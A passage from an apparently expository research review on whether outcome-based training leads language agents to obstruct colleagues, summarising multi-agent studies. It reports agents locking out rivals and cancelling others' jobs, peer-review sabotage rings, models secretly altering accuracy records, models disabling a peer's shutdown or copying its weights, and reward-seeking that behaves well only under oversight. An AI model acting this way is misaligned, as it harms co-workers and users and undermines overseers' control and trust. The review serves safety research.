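Weis and colleagues used two training methods. One was advantage actor-critic, a standard form of independent learning. The other, Predictive Policy Improvement, trained a network to predict moves, observations and rewards, then used it to simulate 15 rounds ahead. It chose moves according to

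$$\pi(a\mid x)\propto p(a\mid x)\,\exp\bigl(\beta\,\hat Q(x,a)\bigr)$$

where *x* is the history, *p* is the network's predicted probability of move *a*, Q̂ is the simulated return and β controls how strongly the return affects the choice. The researchers then retrained the network on the games that resulted. Both methods used only the agent's own reward.

Learners trained by either method came to cooperate with each other, on average over ten runs. Weis and colleagues then removed one feature at a time. When they told learners which opponent they faced, the learners ended in mutual defection. The same happened when learners played only against another learner. (For the predictive method, this second test also replaced the games used for initial training with random moves, but the standard method had no such initial training and gave the same result.)

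To find out why, the researchers separated the process into steps. An agent trained only against fixed opponents learned to identify each opponent during the game and switch to the most profitable response. Its weights didn't change during a game, so it adapted using the history it had seen. This is called **in-context learning**.

Next, they froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned **extortion**, which means making cooperation just worthwhile for the partner while keeping most of the benefit. Suppose an extorter never cooperates after its partner defects, and cooperates five times in seven after its partner cooperates. A partner that always defects averages 0 per round, while one that always cooperates loses 1 each round and gains 2 in five rounds out of seven, averaging about 0.43. An adapting partner will therefore cooperate, and the extorter will average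 about 1.29, more than the 1 it would get from mutual cooperation. In the experiment, new agents trained by the standard method averaged about 1.25 and those trained by the predictive method about 0.9.

Finally, two extorters trained against each other. If both followed the rule in the example and never changed, they would end up in mutual defection, since neither cooperates after a defection. But each cooperative move lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's chance of cooperating next round by five sevenths, which adds about 1.43 to the agent's expected payoff. Both therefore have a reason to cooperate more, and both learn to. Weis and colleagues saw cooperation increase within games and over training, but with the standard method some pairs later fell back into mutual defection.

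These steps also explain the two failures. An agent that already knows its opponent doesn't need to adapt during the game, so the opponent can't extort it. An agent that meets only one other learner has little reason to learn to adapt. Piche and colleagues' greedy language models also trained only with copies of themselves, although language models can already learn in context. Weis and colleagues suggest that varied partners would help such models cooperate too, but they tested only small networks in one two-player game.

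### Colleagues who can't answer

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a player sees at once that its partner has defected, knows who did it, and can defect in the next round. In shared office work, a colleague may not notice that they have been obstructed, know who did it, or be able to retaliate. For example, if an agent slows down a colleague's build, the colleague may blame a busy server.

Finding the source of a failure is hard even with good records. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) reports that tracing a failure to one agent in a team of language models is often subtle and takes people considerable effort. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, explain that the visible error often comes well after the mistake that caused it. Their method finds the responsible step more often than earlier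 methods, by about 3.5 and 4.4 percentage points on two sets of failures. But it needs a complete log in which only one agent acts at a time, and it looks for the earliest step whose correction would have saved the task. Like the simplest definition of harm, it therefore fails when two agents each do enough to ruin a task, because correcting either one's mistake alone would not save it.

How much this weakens retaliation depends on how long the agents work together. Suppose a colleague on the build server identifies the blocker with probability *q*, retaliates permanently if it does, and otherwise carries on as before. Blocking brings no net gain if *q* × 0.25γ/(1 − γ) is at least 0.15. When the chance of sharing another task is 0.9, identifying the blocker 7 per cent of the time is enough to deter blocking. When the chance is 0.5, the colleague has to identify the blocker 60 per cent of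 the time. A colleague that guesses wrong will block an innocent agent, which may retaliate in turn.

In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), 120 people played Cleanup in groups of five. Groups cleaned the river more, and earned more, when players could tell each other apart and see how much each had recently cleaned. Trained agents showed the same difference, but their reward also included a penalty for cleaning less than the group average. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether agents trained on outcomes alone would behave better when others can identify them.

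A colleague that knows which agent did the harm may still lack permission to stop that agent's jobs. A person could complain to a manager, who might give the agent less work, much as agents in the partner-selection experiment avoided defectors. But losing work affects what the agent learns only if it lowers the agent's return within the same training episode.

Training with varied partners could even teach an agent to choose whom it obstructs. During training, Weis and colleagues' learners often defected once they recognised a fixed opponent that didn't play like tit-for-tat. An office agent trained this way might interfere with an unattended job or a person who has gone home, but leave alone colleagues who can retaliate. To test this, researchers could train language models on individual reward in a shared workspace, vary whether colleagues can trace interference and respond to it, and compare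 how the models treat those who can and those who can't.

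## What current language agents do to each other in shared work

Several research groups have had commercial language models work side by side and recorded how the agents treat one another. They varied the models, the instructions and what each agent could do to the others' work. None compared how often the same model obstructs its co-workers before and after outcome-based training, so the results show how finished models behave, but not which part of their training led to that behavior.

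### Three agents with incompatible orders

Anthropic based one experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use. In each episode, three copies of the same Claude model were told to translate a Python program on a shared machine, each into a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Each episode lasted four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 with each model.

Every model quickly treated the others' interference as deliberate, although they were following orders too. The agents disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that kept stopping rival processes, and disguised their code as another agent's. These acts are obstruction because the three versions were competing for one place, and an agent gained by locking out rivals that could otherwise replace its work.

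Making each agent value the others' success more wouldn't resolve this conflict. At most one of the three can succeed, so the team sum is 1 whichever language wins. An agent that valued the others' success as much as its own would have reason to avoid wasted effort, but not to prefer one language to another. Only the people who gave the orders could choose the language, so the most useful thing an agent could do was stop and ask them.

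An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on how to end the conflict. Most episodes with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent ended by truce. In many truces, the agents apologised in notes left with the code, removed their harmful scripts and asked for a person to intervene.

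The 98 per cent figure measures only how the episodes ended. In some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor Mythos Preview, one agent first locked the others out, then restored their access and negotiated. Counting every episode that contained a lockout would make the agents look worse, and on a real project a lockout might do damage before the agent lifted it.

A truce may not give users what they asked for either. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to a performance contest between the three languages. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but would probably favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be seen "metric shopping". The losing agents then abandoned their users' instructions under a rule the agents had made themselves.

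All the models were given conflicting orders and the power to lock other agents out, and none was told about the other agents in advance. Because these conditions were the same for every model, they can't explain why Mythos 5 behaved differently from Sonnet 4.6, but they may explain why the conflict started. Anthropic didn't report a version in which the agents knew about each other from the start, or one in which they couldn't interfere with each other's accounts. It also compared released models that differ in many ways besides their training on outcomes. Anthropic suspects that the older models escalated because they failed to consider the other agents' goals, which would be a failure of understanding more than of regard for others.

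### Crowding and keeping apart

In the same report, agents with no conflicting orders flooded a job queue. The flooding was collateral interference unless some agents gained from it at others' expense. Anthropic's explanation is that copies of one model tend to make the same choice in similar situations, so when one agent chooses badly, they all do.

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), agents decided at each step whether to try to use a shared resource, without knowing its capacity or how many other agents there were. When the resource was scarce, greater model diversity and reinforcement learning both increased overload. When it was plentiful, they brought overload close to zero. This links reinforcement learning to harm between agents, but the harm is crowding, which doesn't require any agent to gain from another's failure.

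Agents can also avoid interfering with each other by working mostly separately. When Anthropic had groups of 80 agents build a game, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes to the shared code and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980. Few were accepted, because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on the same files and still got most of their changes accepted. A low rate of conflict is therefore weak evidence that a model takes care not to interfere with other agents, unless the agents' work overlaps.

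### One agent for each user

The migration orders could not all be carried out, but most requests that compete for time or money leave room for compromise. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a coordinator, a single agent serving every user, with a team in which each user had a separate agent. They wrote 77 scenarios in four environments and tested up to five models in each, without training any of them. The MAMUBench benchmark contains 74 of the scenarios.

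The table shows results for two Claude models in three of the environments, as a percentage of the best possible outcome. The agents in these teams could message each other.

| Environment | What users share | Coordinator, Opus 5 | Team, Opus 5 | Coordinator, Sonnet 5 | Team, Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research cluster | An overnight computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Merge queue | Test machines before a software release | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
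| Clinic | A full appointment calendar | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

In the fourth environment, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip, and one user made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured that request about twice as often as the teams did.

Without messages, teams on the research cluster fell to 7 per cent with Opus 5 and 2 per cent with Sonnet 5. At the clinic, however, Opus 5 teams did better without messages, at 81.0 per cent against 69.5 per cent with them, on the episodes run both ways. The clinic's agents could still read shared patient notes, so they had another way to pass on information.

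Much of the loss came from agents that did too little. As teams on the cluster grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66 to 10 per cent for Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 per cent for GPT-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model. Larger teams also lost value by spending the budget on jobs that never finished. At the clinic, Sonnet 5 agents often offered urgent patients a place on a waiting list or self-care advice when they should have moved a routine appointment. A patient's agent gains nothing when another patient goes without treatment.

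### Stopping someone else's job

Agents in the research cluster also had a reason to obstruct. In one scenario, four researchers had 92 jobs that would start automatically. Together the jobs needed 288 million tokens, the units used to count language-model output, but the budget was 100 million. At their planned speeds, the jobs would use about 320,000 tokens a minute and exhaust the budget in a little over five hours, while most of them needed fifteen hours to finish. Somebody had to stop some of the jobs so that the rest could finish.

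One researcher, Nadia, needed 72 million tokens for tests that would inform a product launch. Another, Rosa, needed 90 million for an experiment she hadn't yet scheduled, and she had told her agent that the job could wait. A coordinator had all this information and could fit Nadia's tests and five of a third researcher's ten runs into 99 million tokens. In a team, Nadia's agent wouldn't learn that Rosa's job could wait unless Rosa's agent told it.

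Stopping Rosa's job without asking is obstruction, because the agent that does it gains from the tokens it frees. Doing so may also raise the team's total score, since Rosa loses little. Paliskara and colleagues found that episodes in which agents stopped others' jobs without agreement or notice usually had higher group scores than other episodes of the same scenario, though they considered the behaviour undesirable for users. If stopping the jobs caused the higher scores, training on the group's score would reinforce the behaviour.

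Models differed widely in how often they did this. GPT and Qwen agents did it 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode, Sonnet 5 agents 0.59 times, and Opus 5 agents never. A Claude model judged whether the owner had consented, and the researchers didn't check its judgements against people's. Errors in those judgements probably can't explain the gap between never and several times per episode, but smaller differences are less certain.

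The permissions made all this easy. Every agent learned from a policy file that it could cancel any job on the cluster, whoever owned it, and that a log would record who had done so. The victims could find out who was responsible, which might deter cancellations in a repeated game. The log didn't deter GPT and Qwen agents, perhaps because the work ended at nine the next morning and left little time for retaliation. Opus 5 agents had the same permissions but never used them this way, so the permissions were not enough to cause the behaviour.

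Agents also overrode other users' requests. In the personal-assistant environment, Paliskara and colleagues counted an override whenever an agent's edit to the shared order or booking violated another user's particular request and left that user worse off. Between 65 and 77 per cent of team episodes contained at least one override, depending on the model.

Many of these failures probably came from ignorance. An agent would send its user's request to the agent about to place the order, but in a third to a half of cases the message wasn't yet in the second agent's context when it ordered. The final order then honoured the request in only 19 to 36 per cent of cases, compared with 56 to 68 per cent when the second agent had the message. The count of overrides includes both accidental interference, where an agent deletes a dish because it hasn't read a message, and cases where an agent has read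 the message and gains from deleting the dish to stay under the spending cap.

### What helped, and where

The researchers did not change the models' weights, so any improvement shows how much of the problem depended on instructions or on the platform. On the cluster, Paliskara and colleagues added a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own, and told it to direct the budget to where it would do the most good. Every version with a lead did better than the team without one. When they also told the lead to rank jobs strictly by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator, though the coordinator had not received that instruction.

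At the clinic, three instructions raised success from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent for Opus 5 and from 65.3 to 91.8 per cent for Sonnet 5, above the coordinators' results in both cases. Agents had to book urgent patients for the same day, act on information that arrived through another caller, and make the booking before ending the call. In the merge queue, both models reached 97 per cent when agents were told which changes mattered most and a lead dropped the least important one at the start, though there were only five episodes per scenario.

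A lead made almost no difference to the personal assistants. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 episodes and let only a lead place the order, the assistants honoured the request in 47.4 per cent of them, compared with 45.5 per cent in a plain rerun. Preventing an agent from placing the order while it had unread messages raised the rate to 73.1 per cent for Opus 5, and from 30.3 to 62.3 per cent for Sonnet 5. Written house rules against overriding other people's choices helped somewhat, but the overrides continued.

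These fixes address different causes. The cluster teams had nobody to set priorities, the clinic agents had the wrong idea of what to do, and the personal assistants acted before reading. None of the fixes required the agents to value their colleagues more. But they work only if somebody controls the whole workspace, which may not be true when agents from different companies interact.

### Sabotage as a listed option

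*When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li et al., 2026) describes a simulated research conference in which sabotage was equally easy for every agent. Fifty language-model agents submitted papers for ten rounds and reviewed their rivals' papers. A reviewer could give a paper its honest score or a score two levels lower. Any dishonest score had a 1 per cent chance of an audit, which suspended the reviewer for two rounds.

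Ten of the agents belonged to two rings of five, whose members could also give each other top scores. The prompt told agents outside the rings to get as many of their own papers accepted as possible. It told ring members to maximise the ring's total, except in one condition where they too were told to maximise only their own. The table shows the percentage of chances to sabotage a paper that agents took.

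| Model and rule | Outside the rings | Ring members |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, same submission limit for all | 12 | 75 |
| DeepSeek, limit rises with past scores | 20 | 80 |
| Qwen, same limit for all | 13 | 30 |
| Qwen, limit rises with past scores | 11 | 32 |
| DeepSeek, same limit, own papers only | 12 | 39 |
| Qwen, same limit, own papers only | 15 | 26 |

A ring's joint goal gives its members a reason to sabotage more. Pushing an accepted paper below the cut frees one place, which goes to some rejected paper. If a reviewer has *q* papers among the *Q* rejected ones, and each is equally likely to get the place, then

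$$\text{gain for one reviewer}=\frac{q}{Q},\qquad \text{gain for a ring of }k=\frac{kq}{Q}$$

With 30 rejected papers and two per reviewer, a lone reviewer gains 0.07 of an accepted paper and a ring of five gains 0.33, at the same risk of an audit. Harming one rival normally helps less when there are many rivals, but a ring recovers some of that benefit.

When ring members had to count only their own papers, they no longer had this reason. A simple program that maximised its own payoff then sabotaged 14 per cent of the time inside a ring and 17 per cent outside, but 44 per cent of the original difference remained for DeepSeek and 71 per cent for Qwen. The instruction to work for the ring therefore explains some of the sabotage, and being told about an alliance explains much of the rest. Li and colleagues connect this to earlier evidence that language models favour their own group. Such a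 bias could come from human writing as easily as from reinforcement learning, and the experiment can't show which because it used models that had already been trained.

The designers gave the agents a way to harm others, as with the beam in Gathering, so the result doesn't show whether agents would find their own way to sabotage others in a workspace that didn't offer one.

The problem would not have shown up in the conference's overall result. With DeepSeek agents and the same submission limit for all, allowing sabotage raised the total value of the accepted papers by about 8 per cent, perhaps because authors then held back fewer papers. As on the research cluster, the group total could improve even when individuals were harmed.

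### Competition during training

Agents can also interact during training. In *The Missing Half*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train three copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on coding problems. In the prompt, the researchers told the copies that they were competing to become the final winner, and gave their recorded accuracies as 75, 80 and 70 per cent. The researchers repeated the training ten times for each copy.

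All three copies sometimes wrote code that secretly altered the accuracy records, and the copy with the highest recorded accuracy did this least often. The researchers' measure doesn't show how often the copies attacked each other, because it combines two kinds of tampering. An agent that lowers a rival's record is obstructing the rival, because it benefits from the rival's lower rank, while an agent that raises its own record is cheating, which harms rivals only through the ranking.

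The training reward depended only on whether the code solved the problem, so the incentive to change a record came entirely from the prompt. The measure also counts a training run as risky if the behaviour occurred even once, including at the start, so a high score can reflect behaviour the model already had before training.

Zhang and colleagues tracked a different case over time, in which one model had instructions to leak confidential data while it solved coding problems. With a reward only for correct code, the share of attempts that leaked data fell quickly and stayed low. The model tended to write the harmful code instead of a solution, so those attempts earned little. The share rose when the researchers added a reward for following instructions.

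In this case, outcome reward weakened a harmful behaviour and a reward for obedience strengthened it, which is a reason not to blame outcome reward for everything that goes wrong in training. But the model had no co-worker to harm, and leaking the data didn't help it solve the problem. A more capable model might also write one program that both solves the problem and leaks the data. It would then keep its full reward, so training on outcomes would no longer discourage the leak.

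### Agents that protect each other

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested eight models and found that all of them sometimes protected another model, although nobody had told them to. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, describes scenarios in which one model had to grade another's work or manage the files containing its weights, and doing the job faithfully would lead to the other model's shutdown. If language models were generally hostile to other agents, we would expect them to readily let the other model be shut down.

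Some models protected a peer model by inflating its scores, disabling the shutdown mechanism or copying its weights to another server. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown in 99.7 per cent of trials when it had a record of good relations with the peer. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to do the task and argued that the peer deserved an appeal. Models protected cooperative peers more often, but also protected uncooperative ones.

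It is unclear how much this reveals about the models' motives. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* cites critics who suggest that the models were imitating human behaviour or had recognised a test. Yujin Potter, one of the researchers, replied that the name "peer-preservation" describes an outcome, not a motive. Kahn also reports that Google DeepMind researchers attribute earlier cases of models resisting their own shutdown largely to prompts that stressed the importance of the goal. Dawn Song, who led the peer study, said that her team's prompts contained no such language. The prompts did describe past dealings with the other model, which may have been enough to suggest loyalty.

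The results fit with the migration experiment if we compare what the agents had to lose. A model that spared a peer gave up no share of a scarce resource, so even a very small weight on the peer's interests could make protection the better choice. In the migration experiment, an agent that spared its rivals risked failing at its own task. The same model could therefore protect a colleague in one setting and lock it out in the other with the same attitude toward it.

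Anthropic also found that agents cooperated in a market. It gave three to eight sellers the goal of maximising their own profits, and those with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Sellers without one matched each other's prices through the public listings. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that some OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

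Agents that cooperate with each other can still obstruct people, who are also their co-workers. An agent that disables another agent's shutdown can succeed only by stopping the person in charge from doing what they are trying to do. A developer who trained agents to avoid harming other agents, and measured nothing else, might make this kind of obstruction more common.

### Instructions, permissions and training

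Changing an instruction while keeping the model fixed had large effects, for example at the clinic and in the peer-review rings. The effect of permissions is harder to isolate. In one version of the research cluster, only the team lead could modify jobs, so the other agents couldn't stop each other's work. But this version also added the lead, and teams with a lead that could only give advice improved too. A cleaner test would let each agent cancel only its own jobs and keep the rest of the setup the same.

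Comparing models under the same instructions and permissions shows that behavior depends on the model, but not why, because Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol differ in size, pretraining data and every later stage of training. To find out whether outcome reward is responsible, researchers need to compare copies of one model from before and after it was trained with that reward.

*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) came closest to this comparison. It tested three versions of each of seven open model lines, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters: a base version trained only to predict text, a version fine-tuned to imitate example answers, and a final version trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of the same version played social dilemmas with each other for 200 rounds and were shown either the last two rounds or the last forty.

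Averaged over six games, seeing more history reduced cooperation by about 1 percentage point for the base versions, 8 for the fine-tuned versions and 11 for the final versions. With the longer history, the fine-tuned and final versions also cooperated less than the base versions in every game, on average. For example, in a public goods game where each unit contributed returned 0.4 units to every player, the base versions contributed 57 per cent of the time, the fine-tuned versions 34 per cent and the final versions 31 per cent.

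Most of the change had therefore appeared before the final stage, and that stage's further effect on how models responded to history was small enough to be due to chance. Only one of the seven final versions had gone through GRPO, and the others had mostly learned from preferences between answers. In one model line that Liu and colleagues followed through seven stages, a later round of reinforcement learning on instruction-following raised cooperation again. Their games measure cooperation and free-riding, not whether an agent stops a colleague's work, so they don't answer the question about obstruction. They show that someone comparing a base model with a finished one could blame outcome reward for something that imitation had already caused.

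Researchers could make the missing comparison by training two copies of a fine-tuned model. They would train one on its own task success in a shared workspace, and give the other the same amount of training in a setting where stopping a colleague's job brings no advantage. They could then put the original model and both copies on the research cluster, with identical instructions and permission to cancel any job, and count how often each stops others' work without asking. The expense is a serious obstacle, since running each MAMUBench scenario once with a team of Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion tokens.

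## Whether training on outcomes explains behaviour with new colleagues

Until someone runs that comparison, evidence on the fourth premise has to come from studies of other behaviours. The premise is that what an agent learns under outcome reward persists with new colleagues and new tasks. Results from small models give little reason to assume this. The models that Tran and Yu trained to start price wars mostly did so only in situations like those in their training. Larger models trained on many kinds of task may transfer more of what they learn. Researchers have looked for such transfer in cheating, in how far models follow their grader's preferences, and in cooperation.

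### Narrow habits and broad ones

A coding agent that has learned to stop a colleague's job on a shared test server may have learned a narrow habit, such as ending any process that occupies the server, or a broad one of removing whatever prevents it from succeeding. On the training server, both habits lead to the same commands and earn the same reward. The agent's behaviour would differ only on other tasks. If it later has to book a meeting room, the narrow habit would have no effect, while the broad one might lead it to cancel a colleague's booking.

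*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* states the general principle that we should expect AI systems to have patterns of thought that lead to behaviour which causes training to select those patterns. But models with very different patterns could all behave in the way training favours, including one that wants reward, one with a set of habits for particular contexts, and one with an almost arbitrary long-term goal.

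What training selects can at least be put into an equation. Biologists use the Price equation to follow how common a trait becomes from one generation to the next, and *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to language models. Each possible answer to a prompt gets a trait score *s*, for example 1 if the agent stops a colleague's job and 0 if it doesn't. If *T* is the average score over all the answers the model might give, then after one training step

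$$T_{t+1}-T_t=\mathrm{Cov}(\omega_t,s)$$

where ω is the factor by which the step multiplies an answer's probability. The covariance is positive when the answers that become more probable tend to be those with the trait. (The full equation has a second term, for traits that change between generations. It is zero here because an answer keeps the same score throughout training.)

In the first example of outcome reward, the agent succeeded in all three attempts in which it stopped its colleague's job and in two of the five in which it waited. Suppose that one training step multiplies the probability of each successful attempt by 1.15 and of each failure by 0.75, so that the average factor is 1. The share of attempts that stop the job rises from 3/8, or 0.375, to 3 × 1.15/8, or about 0.431, and the difference of 0.056 is the covariance between stopping the job and the factor.

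The trait can spread without causing the success. If the agent also happened to write curt status messages in those three attempts, curtness would have the same covariance and spread just as fast. A tendency to accidentally overwrite colleagues' files could spread the same way.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* includes a simulation with so few prompts and answers that every quantity can be calculated exactly. Every version used the same rewards and differed only in which answers had the trait. The reward curves were therefore identical, but the trait's frequency changed differently in each version. A developer who watches only the reward can't tell whether obstruction is spreading.

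The equation covers only the prompts in the training set. A training step also changes the model's answers to other prompts, because they depend on the same weights, but the covariance doesn't measure the size of that change. So the equation can explain why an agent obstructs colleagues on the training server, but not what the agent will do when it books a meeting room.

### Why varied training might favour broader strategies

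*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research and others, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that aims to measure the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. A developer who knew which pressure produced a bad trait could remove that pressure instead of training against the trait. For instance, when agents on the shared build server are rewarded individually, scarcity is one such pressure, and adding a second server removes it.

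Variety in the training tasks may push a model towards strategies that work on every kind of task. Suppose a model has 1,000 training episodes. If they all use the same kind of task, a habit that works only on that kind may be reinforced 1,000 times. If they are spread evenly over 100 kinds, the same habit can help in only ten. A strategy that works on every kind, such as working out what the grader will check, can still help in all 1,000.

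*Physics of RL* examines this idea with a mathematical toy model. Its hypothesis is that more diverse reinforcement learning makes **reward-seeking** more likely, meaning that the model reasons about what will earn reward and acts on the answer. In the toy model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at the start, as long as training is diverse enough. Each time the starting probability falls tenfold, the diversity needed rises by a roughly constant factor.

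A reward-seeking strategy would carry over to new colleagues more easily than a habit of ending one kind of process. Whether the agent then obstructed them would depend on what it expected a grader to score. Varied training could also favour a considerate strategy, such as checking who owns a process before stopping it, but only if enough of the tasks included colleagues whose losses lowered the agent's reward. Agents that train alone in sandboxes don't meet this condition, even when their tasks vary greatly.

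### Following the grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward-seeking grows as a large model is trained. They used checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different stages) from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

A reward-seeking model and one that does what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards what they intend. To tell the two kinds of model apart, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewards completing the task and a company leadership that prefers honesty. The second copy's reversed the two preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise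 to a supervisor. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which they broke it, out of about 300 in each case.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Late | 87 | 9 | 78 |

The finding is the gap, not the 87 per cent, because the late checkpoint already broke the promise about that often before it saw any documents. The early checkpoint's rate fell well below its starting level under both sets of documents. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made both copies more honest. The comparison therefore shows that the late checkpoint's honesty depended much more than the early one's on what it believed the grader wanted. It doesn't show that training made the model less honest by default.

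Højmark and colleagues tested whether later checkpoints simply learn more from documents of any kind, using 14 coding evaluations and documents about preferences in coding style. When the documents described a conflict between the grader's preferences and those of users or developers, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. When the conflict was between two other authorities, responses changed comparatively little or not at all from earlier to later checkpoints. A general improvement in learning from documents is therefore unlikely to explain the shift towards the grader, although the strength of that shift varied between evaluations.

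This is better evidence for transfer than a comparison of two released models, because the checkpoints come from one training run and the invented preferences were new to them. But breaking a promise to a supervisor isn't obstruction, because the model gains from finishing the task and would gain as much if the supervisor lost nothing.

The result also suggests that whether the behaviour transfers may depend on the situation. A reward-seeking agent on a shared server might stop a colleague's job if it expected a score for its own result, but leave the job alone if it expected a grader to look at its conduct. Højmark and colleagues expect models to think about graders more in some situations than in others, perhaps in tasks that resemble their training but not in ordinary conversation. A shared workspace with files, commands and tests closely resembles training.

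This weakens the case for judging conduct during training, as OpenAI plans to do. A grader that rewards an agent for checking who owns a process could teach it to check wherever it expects such a grader. An agent that checks for this reason scores as well as one that checks out of concern for the owner, so training cannot penalise it. Alex Meinke, one of Højmark's co-authors, makes the same point more generally in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026), writing that competent reward-seekers behave well under oversight but would misbehave once they predict that graders are absent, imperfect or open to manipulation.

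Højmark and colleagues put the preferences into training documents because a capable model may recognise a preference stated in its prompt as a test. In some examples, the model sided with users because it thought graders would reward this. Tests for obstruction face the same difficulty, since an agent may leave its colleagues alone during an evaluation because it has noticed that it is being evaluated.

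Reading an agent's reasoning only partly reveals whether it is seeking reward. In evaluations designed to bring out reward-seeking, the two o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent.

Outcome-based training doesn't seem to produce reward-seeking every time. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify, and didn't find the effect. The toy model would predict this if Olmo's training was shorter or less varied than o3's, but the two models also differ in many other ways.

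### From cheating on tests to misconduct elsewhere

An agent can also earn a high reward by cheating, for example by writing a program that contains the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. Researchers call this **reward hacking**. Meinke distinguishes it from reward-seeking. The boat that circled in a lagoon to collect points was hacking its reward, but it wasn't seeking reward because it had no concept of it. A model that decides against cheating only because a grader might catch it is seeking reward without hacking it.

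Cheating on a test needn't harm a colleague, but learning to cheat might make a model treat colleagues worse. Outcome reward could then lead to harm between agents without ever rewarding it. The spread of one bad habit to misconduct in unrelated situations is called **emergent misalignment**. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic demonstrated it in 2025, in models that learned reward hacking in the environments Anthropic uses for its own products.

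Golechha and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute looked for the same effect outside Anthropic's training systems, and published their code and model checkpoints so that others can check the result. In discussion of the study, a reader pointed out that rates of misalignment were low in every evaluation except Frame Colleague, which is the one closest to the question of obstruction. Framing a colleague would be obstruction if the model escaped blame or won work because suspicion fell on someone else, but harm without obstruction if the model gained nothing.

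Højmark and colleagues found a related effect in versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that other researchers had trained to cheat. Changing what the unmodified model believed about its grader shifted its behaviour by 33 percentage points on average, compared with 86 points for a version trained to cheat. Training on one kind of cheating therefore made the model more responsive to its beliefs about graders in tests it hadn't trained on.

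One proposed remedy is **inoculation prompting**, in which the training prompt asks for or permits cheating. A model that cheats is then following its instructions, so training is less likely to teach it to defy them. According to Højmark and colleagues, this partly prevents the spread but can still lead to undesirable behaviour elsewhere. In the experiments by Golechha and colleagues, the prompt that asked the model to hack produced the highest average rate of misalignment, which seems to conflict with Anthropic's results. One of the researchers agreed with a reader that the low rates and fairly wide error bars make it hard to conclude much.

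A developer could try the same remedy on obstruction by telling agents in training that they may stop any job on the server. The agents might then learn to stop jobs only when they have permission, as intended, or they might learn to stop jobs whether or not they have it. To find out which, the developer would have to test them under instructions that withhold permission.

The outcome rewards in these studies contain a loophole. An agent that cannot cheat learns no cheating that could spread. To attribute the spread to outcome reward in general, researchers would have to compare a model that learned to cheat with one that had the same amount of training on tests it couldn't cheat.

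Good conduct can spread as well. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated an OpenAI study that rewarded models for traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open model, with GRPO for 100 steps, each using 16 attempts at 32 prompts. The model improved in subject areas left out of training and became harder to corrupt with instructions to play a harmful character. Two other models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their artificial training data wasn't good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

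The reward in that experiment depended on conduct, so the experiment isn't evidence about outcome reward. But it suggests that if training directly rewarded how a model treats colleagues, that behaviour could carry over to new settings. It also suggests that the same training may affect one model much more than another.

### Reasoning models that contribute less

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. Developers usually train them by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. If this training weakens a model's regard for others, reasoning models should cooperate less than ordinary models, even in games they weren't trained on.

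*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared the two kinds of model in several economic games. In its public goods game, each of four players either contributes everything it has or keeps it. The contributions double and all four players share the total equally. Each unit contributed gives every player half a unit, so the contributor loses 0.5 and the other three gain 1.5 between them. Contributing is therefore worthwhile for an agent that values others' gains more than a third as much as its own. The table shows how often each model cooperated in 100 trials.

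| Model without and with reasoning | Public goods game | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 96, 20 | 95, 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 100, 2 | 96, 3 |
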